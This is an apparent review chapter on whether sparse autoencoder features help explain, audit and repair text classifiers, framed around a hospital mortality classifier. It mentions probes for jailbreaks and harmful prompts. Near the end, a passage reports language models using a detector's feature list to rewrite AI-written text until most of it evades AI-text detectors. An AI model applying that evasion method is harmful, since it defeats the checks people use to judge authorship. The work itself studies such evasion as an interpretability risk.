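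Removing too few directions from a model can make information it relies on look unimportant. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines the common practice of removing the one direction a probe has found and checking whether the model gets worse. In the models tested, that check suggested the information was unimportant. Removing every direction from which a linear probe could read the information reversed the conclusion. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 when researchers removed the same number of random directions. The paper also found that probes read the information best several layers after the point where removing it did the most damage, so a team that picks a layer for its SAE by probe accuracy may be looking too late in the model.

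Redundancy is a particular concern for CAST because its upper layers train after the formatting features are suppressed. If another feature carries the same information about the template, the upper layers can learn to use it instead. The suppression list therefore guarantees only that certain directions no longer contribute at that layer, and the prediction may still depend on the template.

A clear ablation effect doesn't confirm that a feature's label describes what the model was using. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that a language model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A probe identified these errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 66.7 percent from always giving the more common answer. Pushing activations along the corresponding directions,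 in 29 different configurations, didn't reliably correct any errors. Yet erasing the information lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions did no harm. About 88 percent of the direction for these errors overlapped with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, and the model got worse because the erasure also removed other information it needed.

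### What reconstruction error hides

Every contribution discussed so far belongs to a feature in the dictionary. The reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e}_t = \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$, has no label, but it reaches the upper layers in CAST and in any model that a hospital inspects. A prediction could depend mostly on $\mathbf{e}_t$ while the explanation lists ten plausible clinical features with small contributions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the larger an SAE's reconstruction loss, the less faithful it is as an explanation of the model.

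The usual measure of this loss is variance explained, but an SAE that explains 90 percent of the variance doesn't necessarily explain 90 percent of the decision. Suppose an activation lies at a distance of 10 from the average activation. The SAE misses a tenth of the squared distance, so its error has a length of about 3.2. If the gradient has a length of 0.5 and points the same way as the error, the error contributes about 1.6 to the score from this one token. In the worked example, an extra 1.6 would raise the patient's risk from 31 to 69 percent.

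An explanation should therefore state how much the error contributes to the prediction. The gradient already provides an estimate:

$$A_{\text{error}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$$

A doctor could then see a line such as "not explained by any feature: +0.7" under the list. If that value is larger than most of the named contributions, the list is a poor guide to the prediction. Since the value is also a first-order estimate, the hospital should rerun the classifier without the error and check whether the prediction changes.

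### How often removing a concept changes the answer

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) ran both kinds of test on seven language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. The models classified news by topic, film reviews by sentiment, and tweets by sentiment and offensiveness. The SAEs took one activation per text as input, from near the end of the model, and each method used 20 concepts to explain the decisions.

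*Recovery accuracy* is the share of texts on which the model gives the same answer when it uses the reconstructed activation in place of the real one. The *flip rate* is the share on which removing one concept changes the answer. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities, so it also captures shifts too small to change the answer. Each measure of a concept's effect can be *global*, covering all texts, or *conditional*, covering only those where the concept is active. If a concept is active in 1 percent of notes and removing it changes the answer on half of those, its global flip rate is 0.5 percent and its conditional flip rate is 50 percent. For rare diagnoses, the conditional rate is much more informative.

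Le Bail and colleagues also designed an SAE called ClassifSAE. During training, a small classifier has to reproduce the language model's answers from a subset of the features, and a penalty discourages features that are active in more than a tenth of the texts. They compared it with a plain TopK SAE and with HI-Concept, an earlier non-SAE method that trains its concepts to affect the answer. The ranges below cover the seven models, with each model's results averaged over the four tasks. Similarity is how alike the texts that activate a concept are, according to a separate language model. It serves as a stand-in for interpretability.

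| Method | Recovery accuracy | Conditional flip rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89–98% | 2–16% | 0.06–0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 96–98% | 10–18% | 0.35–0.47 |
| HI-Concept | 98–99.7% | 7–34% | 0.06–0.20 |

Removing an active ClassifSAE concept usually leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, but changes it often enough to show that some concepts matter. HI-Concept's concepts generally have larger effects but are harder to interpret. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully reconcile interpretability with influence on the decision. A hospital that chose a method only because its features were easy to interpret could end up with features that influence the decision less.

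The flip rates should also be read alongside the recovery accuracy, because the researchers remove concepts from the reconstruction, not from the real activation. With the plain SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate for tweet sentiment is 29 percent, the highest for that method. But the recovery accuracy is only 70.5 percent, so for about three tweets in ten the reconstruction leads to a different answer from the real model's, and the concepts relate to that answer instead. ClassifSAE raises recovery accuracy on the same task to 93 percent.

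The study also contains a real example of redundancy. In a test with Pythia 1B classifying news topics, the researchers grouped concepts by the topic they were most active on and removed more and more of each group. With the plain SAE, accuracy at first fell less than with the other methods, but once a whole group was gone, it had fallen about as much as with ClassifSAE. Each of the plain SAE's concepts had looked unimportant on its own because others in its group carried similar information.

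Le Bail and colleagues give an example similar to the template heading. Pythia 1B classified a report of Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news instead of sport. Two sports concepts were active, but the marker "(AFP) AFP", from the news agency Agence France-Presse, strongly activated a concept for world events. They attribute the error to this concept's high activation. Removing the concept's activation for this one report and rerunning the upper layers would test the explanation directly.

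## Are classifiers built on features as accurate as ordinary ones?

A hospital can avoid most of the experiments in the last section by using an SAE probe. But if the probe predicts worse than the classifier it replaces, the hospital will make more errors about patients in exchange for a readable list of features. Most studies compare SAE probes with *activation probes*, which take the language model's raw activations as input. Few include a fine-tuned model, although ClinicalBERT and the baselines in Mu and Chen are fine-tuned.

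The encoder computes the features from the activation, so they can't contain any information about the patient that the activation lacks. An SAE probe could still be more accurate than a probe on the activation itself, for two reasons. First, the encoder's thresholds make each feature a non-linear function of the activation, so a weighted sum of features can separate texts that a weighted sum of the activation's values can't. Second, if a few features match the concepts that matter, a probe restricted to them is less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data. Researchers mostly hoped for the second advantage, which should appear when training data are scarce or when new texts differ from the training texts.

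### Early results in favour of features

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic on recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The classifiers learned from artificial prompts and used each feature's maximum strength over the prompt. On artificial test prompts, classifiers built on features did about as well as those built on raw activations, or slightly better. On prompts written by people, those built on raw activations did slightly better with the larger of the two language models, Claude 3 Sonnet.

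A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage may explain this. If a feature should have a strength of 2.0 and the L1 penalty reduces it to 1.6, the missing 0.4 stays in the error, where a classifier can still use it. Combining the features with the error classifier's prediction closed the gap where features alone had done worse, but it also puts an unlabeled entry in the doctor's list.

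Gallifant and colleagues found a clearer advantage. Their default classifier, which sums and binarises every feature in the dictionary, beat both a classifier based on word counts and a probe on the last token's activation. When they varied the amount of training data in one experiment on toxic text in several languages, the SAE classifier's F1 was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the last-token probe.

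The size of the advantage depends on whether one compares peak or average scores. Across layers and language pairs, the full set of features reached the highest single F1, but a selection of 10 to 50 features had a higher average F1 and varied less. The selected features were those whose average strength differed most between toxic and harmless texts. A hospital has to choose its layer and settings before it sees future patients, so the average seems a better guide than the peak.

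Gallifant and colleagues tested mainly on detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), rather than on medical or legal tasks. They list as open questions how the features perform when the kind of text changes and how well the features match human concepts, both of which matter to a hospital.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. Six tasks involve sorting medical texts by type of cancer or disease, but none involves predicting what will happen to a patient.

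All the classifiers used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. The study compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary method on the test data would be misleading, because anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that does well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used a test they call the *quiver of arrows*. Imagine a researcher with a quiver of five methods. For each task, she trains all five, picks the one with the highest AUC on separate validation data, and records its AUC on the test data. She then adds SAE probes to the quiver and repeats the process. The value of having SAE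 probes is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from all methods}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from the original five})$$

The difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.88. A researcher who chooses by validation AUC picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUC 0.01 lower than with logistic regression.

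With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two texts and varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. The procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 of these harder tasks, but there was still no meaningful average gain. Some of these picks were ties, which the procedure broke in favour of SAEs. Ties occurred because most methods classify all the validation data correctly when there is very little of it.

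The researchers also assigned the wrong label to up to half of the training texts. This made the validation labels unreliable too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activations. The SAE probe did worse on average.

These results matter for hospitals because deaths within 30 days are rare, and a small hospital may have only a few dozen examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same overall pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared eight SAE designs, and newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

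### Text unlike the training data

The evidence on whether features help with *distribution shift*, where new texts differ from the training data, is mixed.

Anthropic's best result for feature classifiers was on shifted text. Bricken and colleagues translated one of their artificial test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or re-encoded it in base64, which represents text as strings of letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on this text, compared with 0.90 for the classifier trained on raw activations.

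Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on eight test sets that differed from the training data, and the probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations. One task was to recognise whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its label described mentions of living rooms, so a reader would not have expected it to fail in French.

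In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results from probes trained to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. For the shifted test, they used prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a harmful text in capitals. They expected a probe with few features to classify the new prompts more accurately because it would be less able to learn spurious patterns.

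Instead, an ordinary activation probe did better, with an AUC of over 0.999 on the new prompts. No single feature could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features could, and they were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on the shifted ones. So the SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly on the shifted prompts. A hospital that tested an SAE probe only on its own notes could easily miss a loss like this.

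The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other negative findings. They don't think SAEs are useless, and they say their comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probe because they had used SAE features to find and remove spurious formatting differences from the data, which the probe might otherwise have learned.

The strongest result in favour of SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. It describes a classifier that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the classifier with Rakuten, so the results are the developers' own claim. The developers trained it on artificial messages to protect customers' privacy, but it had to work on real ones.

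According to Goodfire, the SAE probe found more of the personal data in real messages than any of the activation probes, and lost less accuracy when moved from artificial to real data. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probe. But on English text alone, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did as well as the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and better when partial matches counted.

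Goodfire's probe is also harder to interpret than the mortality example, which has a table of weights. The probe instead passes its features to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Goodfire says the features are very interpretable but doesn't report results that show this. The deployment is therefore some evidence that SAE features can improve accuracy, but very little evidence that they can explain decisions.

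### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the input to the ordinary classifier. Gallifant and colleagues gave their SAE classifier features from every token but gave the ordinary classifier activations from only the last token. If an insult comes early in a long message, the last token's activation may contain little trace of it. Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations by taking the maximum of each number in the activation over all tokens. But each number mixes many concepts, so its maximum could come from almost anything in the text, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works poorly.

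A fairer alternative is an *attention-pooled* probe, which learns how much each token should count:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_{u} e^{\mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}}} \qquad\qquad s = \sum_{t} a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v})$$

Training sets both vectors. The vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines each token's weight $a_t$, and the weights add up to 1. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the probe detects in the tokens, and $s$ is the resulting score. In a discharge note, the probe could learn to give most of the weight to the diagnosis and almost none to the template text.

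Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of datasets when both used only the last token. Pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6 percent, but that share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary methods could also use attention pooling. These percentages come from at most 60 datasets, so each represents a dozen wins or fewer. Still, more than half of the apparent benefit of SAEs disappeared when the baseline improved. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results vanished after the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

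| Study | Task | Inputs to the SAE probe | Compared with | Result for the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Prompts about bioweapons | Maximum over tokens, or last token | Activation probe | Mixed, better on translated and encoded text |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Toxic text, jailbreaks, harmful prompts | Binarised sum over tokens | Word counts, last-token activation probe | Better |
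| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | Last token, or maximum over tokens | Five methods, plus attention pooling | No overall gain |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Maximum over tokens, or one fixed token | Activation probe | Worse on new kinds of prompt |
| Goodfire | Personal data | Each token separately | Activation and attention probes, fine-tuned DeBERTa | Better than other probes, no better than DeBERTa |

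Pooling can't be the whole explanation, since Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both examined pooling. They say an experiment would need to use the same language model, data, feature selection and classifier on both sides to settle the question. Binarising probably isn't the explanation either, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and found no significant benefit.

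The tasks also differ. Goodfire had to classify individual tokens, many of them in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. It also used a smaller dictionary relative to the size of the activation, and suspects that larger dictionaries split concepts too finely for a small training set. In the DeepMind experiment, the language model seemed to have already gathered the relevant information at the end of the prompt, so pooling could add little.

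Researchers also disagree about what the negative results mean. Marks, who has used SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, argues that even a perfect SAE might not give better probes. He says the experiments test whether a classifier that relies on only a few concepts works better on new data, which may not be true no matter how good the concepts are. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

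For a hospital choosing a classifier, Nanda's point matters more, because the predictions affect patients whatever the reason for the accuracy gap. Marks's point matters for the labels, since an SAE probe may have accurate labels even if its predictions are less accurate than an activation probe's.

### How much accuracy readability is worth

Some of the accuracy loss comes from using fewer features. Gallifant and colleagues get their best scores with the whole dictionary, which has up to 131,000 features. Kantamneni and colleagues found that performance improved on almost every dataset as they added features. Bricken and colleagues tried decision trees, which classify prompts through a short series of checks, such as whether a certain feature is active. The trees were easy to understand but less accurate than logistic regression. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a tree when understanding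 matters more than performance, and say raw activations may be preferable when performance matters more. A hospital should therefore measure the accuracy of the version of the classifier that its doctors will read.

A comparison should also measure the loss in patients rather than in AUC. In an invented example, a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, of whom 370 die within 30 days, and it can follow up 1,000. An ordinary classifier puts 220 of the 370 on the follow-up list and an SAE probe puts 210 on it, so using the more readable classifier means that 10 fewer of these patients are followed up each year.

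The benefit is that someone may notice a fault. Suppose that the ordinary classifier relies on the template heading and would miss another 60 patients in the year after the template changes. If $p$ is the chance that such a fault exists, gets past the hospital's tests and is then found by someone reading the list, the SAE probe is the better choice when

$$p \times 60 > 10$$

So $p$ has to be above 17 percent for the SAE probe to be the better choice. If there is a 30 percent chance of an undetected fault and readers would find it half the time, $p$ is 15 percent and the ordinary classifier is slightly better. If the SAE probe caused only 5 patients to miss their follow-up, it would be better than the ordinary classifier. These numbers are made up, but a hospital that accepts a less accurate classifier for safety reasons is making a similar estimate, at least implicitly.

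Even this calculation overstates the benefit of deploying the SAE probe if the hospital can find the fault without deploying it. Developers could train an SAE probe on the same notes, use its features to look for problems in the data that both classifiers would learn from, fix them, and then deploy the ordinary classifier. This is roughly what the DeepMind team did with its formatting differences. If that works, the hospital gets much of the benefit without losing any accuracy.

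A loss of accuracy is harder to avoid when a patient or defendant has a claim to the real reasons for a decision, because the listed reasons must then come from the classifier that made it. How much loss is acceptable depends on what happens after a mistake. A lawyer who reads every clause anyway, and uses the classifier only to decide which to read first, could tolerate a fairly large loss. If a classifier decides who receives follow-up care, more than a small loss seems hard to defend without evidence that the explanations prevent at least as much harm as the lost accuracy causes.

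A small loss of accuracy is also difficult to measure. If a test set contains 180 deaths and a classifier predicts 60 percent of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Testing both classifiers on the same patients gives a more precise comparison, but a hospital may still need several years of data to rule out a difference of 2 or 3 points. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe when the target is known in advance, and giving any SAE alternative the same number of labelled examples. The hospital would then have a fair, if imprecise, estimate of how much accuracy the SAE version loses.

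## Does looking at features help people find faults?

A hospital has good reason to accept a less accurate SAE probe only if someone reading its features is likely enough to find a fault that the hospital's tests missed. That likelihood depends on who is reading. Developers auditing a classifier before use can run experiments on a suspicious feature, while a doctor has only a few minutes and the list of features for one patient. Success by either group is therefore weak evidence that the other would succeed.

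### A fault in artificial training data

Bricken and colleagues found a fault by examining features in bioweapon classifiers they had trained on artificial prompts. They read the prompts that activated the features with the largest weights. One feature had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. But the feature was active on requests for academic formatting, which is no reason to think a prompt safe. It was active in 10 to 15 percent of the prompts in three artificial collections, and most of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had learned a pattern that came from how the prompts were generated.

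Text with this formatting misled both the feature-based classifier and the raw-activation classifier. Both had learned from the same data, so inspecting the features also exposed a fault in the classifier that doesn't use them. A similar search that started from the largest weights on raw activations found a cue with a much smaller effect, which is some evidence that the features made the search easier.

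Fixing the fault was harder. The researchers set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier, and its performance fell on most of the artificial test collections and stayed about the same on prompts written by people. We would expect performance to fall on test data that share the fault. A hospital that removed the template heading would probably see its AUC drop on its own notes too, and might conclude that the heading had been useful. Only data without the pattern can show whether the repair worked, and here performance did not improve on the prompts written by people.

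### Whether simpler methods find the same faults

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to audit two of their 113 datasets and found faults in both. One dataset mixes texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature, active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

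The other dataset, CoLA, is an established collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labeled grammatical, and often those sentences were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25 percent of them.

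Both discoveries started with SAE features, but an ordinary activation probe could have led to the same conclusions. When the researchers ran such a probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation. When a probe trained on CoLA called sentences ungrammatical that the dataset marked as grammatical, the probe was mostly right. The researchers already knew what to look for, so this doesn't prove that they would have noticed either fault without the SAE. Still, finding a fault with features during an audit doesn't show that the features were necessary.

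Kantamneni and colleagues mention two advantages that SAEs still have over probes. Websites already offer labels and examples for many public SAEs, so an auditor can start at once. An SAE can also split a prediction into several independent reasons, while a probe gives only one direction to interpret. This matters when a classifier has more than one fault, because the strongest fault would tend to hide the others in a probe.

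In the CoLA audit, the single feature, an SAE probe with 128 features and the ordinary probe all had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels. On the sentences that the dataset had apparently mislabeled, the single feature was right more often than the SAE probe, which did considerably better than the ordinary probe. The single feature must therefore have been wrong more often on the correctly labeled sentences, so the comparison is less favorable to SAEs than the results on mislabeled sentences suggest.

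Feature labels can also raise false alarms. In a task to recognise places in Italy, the best single feature had an AUC of 0.989. It responds to Italian things but was mislabelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who trusted the label would wrongly suspect that the feature was spurious. A feature for strings of numbers could identify headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, and that feature probably is spurious. An auditor can't distinguish these cases by their labels alone and has to read the texts.

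Finding spurious features also did little to repair the probes that failed on unfamiliar text. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 language model rank the features in three such probes, each with eight features, by relevance. For the "living room" task, it ranked a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on the shifted text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The main problem was that relevant features stopped working, like the living room feature that was inactive on French, and an auditor will not find this problem by searching for irrelevant features.

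### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs may be worse than simple methods when the user already knows the concept of interest, as in "does this text mention dogs?", but powerful when the user wants to find out which concepts matter. An SAE supplies a long list of concepts to choose from, while a probe needs the user to specify one first. Among other uses, the paper proposes using SAEs to find unknown spurious correlations in medical prediction.

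Their main evidence is their own earlier work on hypothesis generation, which tries to find out, for example, what makes people click on a headline. They trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

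Most usefully for an auditor, a discovery made with SAE features can then be checked without them. Suppose the auditor suspects from the features that a template heading predicts death. The hospital can search its notes for the heading and count how many of those patients died. If the label is wrong or the feature misses half the headings, the count will show it. An unreliable feature does more damage in an SAE probe, because the probe keeps using it for every patient.

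The division between known and unknown concepts doesn't fully explain the results of Kantamneni and colleagues. Peng and colleagues classify these results as concerning known concepts, which is right for the 113 classification tasks. But the two dataset audits were meant to discover something unknown, and the simple baseline did about as well there. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve acting on known concepts. A hospital has to both discover the heading's influence and act to stop it.

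### Deciding which features to read

No one can read thousands of features for every classifier, so auditors need a way to choose which ones to read. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool from the bank Capital One and Northeastern University. The example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and its SAE has 6,144 features. For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles on which it is active and counts the model's right and wrong answers. A user can then search for the features whose articles the model most often labels as business when they are about technology.

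In a hospital, the same ranking could show that the mortality classifier raises false alarms unusually often on notes that mention dialysis. Doctors would then know when to doubt the classifier, even if nobody could fix it. But as Kerrigan and colleagues point out, the ranking only measures correlation. Dialysis patients may simply be hard to predict, and the classifier might make the same mistakes even if the feature were removed.

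Ranking many features by error rate also produces some alarming results by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5 percent of notes, and an auditor examines 1,000 features that are each active on ten notes. Even if no feature is related to the errors, about a dozen will have three or more errors among their ten notes. The auditor should therefore check the top of the list against notes not used in the ranking.

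Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five interpretability PhD students who already knew about SAEs. After some training, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the news model. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". The study didn't measure whether they found real faults, or whether they would have found as many without the features.

Some students complained that when they found features with high error rates, they couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's answer was wrong, because the tool showed only a few words around each active token. Some couldn't reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own text. Most wanted to see all the features active on one text, and several wanted to study groups of features together, which makes sense because redundant features often hide each other's effects.

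People don't always need such expertise. For *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 crowdworkers looked at what activated individual neurons in an image classifier and judged whether it was part of the object, a separate object or the background. They flagged 468 of 3,840 neuron-object pairs as spurious. At 10 cents a judgement and about five judgements per pair, this cost roughly $1,900. These judgements took only everyday knowledge, such as that a lake isn't part of a duck. A hospital's audit would need readers from its own wards, because very few people know that a heading belongs to the palliative care team.

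### When a cue counts as a fault

Even a reader with the right knowledge may be unsure whether a feature is spurious. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that distinguish AI-written text from human text. Schools and journals use such detectors to make decisions about people, who have good reason to ask why. The researchers trained SAEs at four layers of a language model, had another model label the features, and kept only features whose labels predicted their activity well. They then used the remaining features in a logistic regression.

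Every AI-text detector the researchers trained was almost perfect on a collection of peer reviews of scientific papers, which made them suspect a flaw in the data. The features showed what the detectors were using. One feature, which responds to double colons after bold section headers, was active on 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o. Another, which responds to opening square brackets, was active on 7 human reviews and more than 22,000 by Llama. Evidence of human authorship included sentences that begin with "I" and the use of "seems" to soften an opinion.

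Dugan and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the detector to decide whether the double colons are spurious. A detector can reasonably use them if AI models format text this way in every context, but it will fail elsewhere if GPT-4o did so only because of the instructions that produced this dataset. Finding out which is true requires reviews from other models and other instructions, because the feature list isn't enough to tell. The same uncertainty applies to the template heading.

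This audit, too, may not have needed an SAE. A baseline logistic regression on about 930 linguistic measurements, such as punctuation marks and parts of speech, was also nearly perfect on the peer reviews. Its weights might have shown the same reliance on punctuation. On more varied text, the regression did clearly worse than the SAE detectors, so SAE features probably add more when the cues are harder to count.

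The researchers also tested whether the explanations match the detectors' behaviour. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove one listed feature at a time, and compared the change in score with the feature's listed importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 on the peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on a broader collection. The list is therefore fairly reliable for auditing the reviews, and less reliable for general text. In an informal check of some labels, about half were nearly exact and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

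A list of features that helps an auditor can also help someone evade the classifier. When language models were given the list of active features and revised AI-written texts three times, 60 to 100 percent of the texts got past the detectors, compared with at most 8.7 percent when the models were only asked to make the text sound more human. This suggests that the list is fairly complete, but it is also a reason to be careful about who sees the explanation when the person affected by the classification also writes the text.

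### Removing a fault after finding it

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted features from a trained classifier. They tested it on the task of telling professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so a classifier could get every answer right by learning either one. Neither more data of the same kind nor a test set drawn from it would show which one the classifier had learned.

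SHIFT first estimates how much each SAE feature influences the classifier. It refines gradient attribution by measuring the slope at ten points as the feature shrinks to zero, instead of only at the start. A person then inspects the influential features and removes those they judge irrelevant to the profession. A second version also retrains the classifier on the edited activations. The researchers scored the results on balanced data, which included female professors and male nurses. In the table, a gender score near 50 percent means that the classifier's answers no longer follow gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that it classifies least accurately.

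| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is the strongest evidence that reading features can help repair a classifier. It is especially relevant to a hospital where every palliative patient's note has the heading, because that hospital has no balanced notes to train on.

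SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted signal beforehand, but the experiment is an easy test of that claim because the researchers arranged the data so that gender would be the problem, and gender is one of the first things most auditors of biographies would check. The newer method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) needs fewer features and much less computing time on the same task, but its users also look specifically for features related to gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces SHIFT's human judge with an automated one to compare the quality of different SAEs. All of this work is better evidence about removing a known fault than about finding an unknown one.

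Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, show why removal can fail. Deleting gender from a job application achieves little, they point out, if the name "Alice" is still there. CAST has the same problem if other features carry information about the template. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract the unwanted features and add a penalty during training:

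$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \beta \sum_{j \in A} \lvert \boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j \rvert$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is the classifier's weights on the activation, $A$ is the set of unwanted features and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. If the weights point partly along an unwanted direction, the dot product and the penalty are large. $\beta$ sets how strongly training avoids unwanted directions. The penalty also discourages the classifier from using similar directions, including some not in $A$.

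The method was tested on toxic messages, on people's preferences between chatbot replies, and on conversations in which a doctor has to distinguish pneumonia from an upper respiratory infection. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Features removed | Features removed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 41.0 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 69.0 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
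| Diagnosis | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Removing the features without the penalty made almost no difference or slightly worsened the results. The full method also beat every conventional technique it was compared with, but on the diagnosis task its lead over the best of these was only 3 points, about the size of its standard error over six training runs, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

SHIFT improved its classifier a great deal without any such penalty, perhaps because gender was one strong signal whose features a person could identify almost completely. Wu and colleagues dealt with many weaker signals and had a language model choose which features to remove, using guidelines written by people. The model marked a feature as unwanted if its meaning was clear but not definitely relevant to the task. This rule is strict for medicine, because a feature for "lives alone" might be only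 "probably" relevant to a diagnosis and would be removed, although a doctor could have a good reason to keep it. The higher scores show that the method helps on average, but not that each removed feature was a fault.

### A reader with one prediction

A doctor who sees a single list can notice only what is active on that patient's note. If 3 percent of notes have the template heading, a doctor who reads 30 lists has a 60 percent chance of seeing the heading feature at least once. A developer with 50,000 notes has about 1,500 examples of it. The doctor also cannot easily find out whether the heading affects other patients, and may reasonably assume somebody has already checked.

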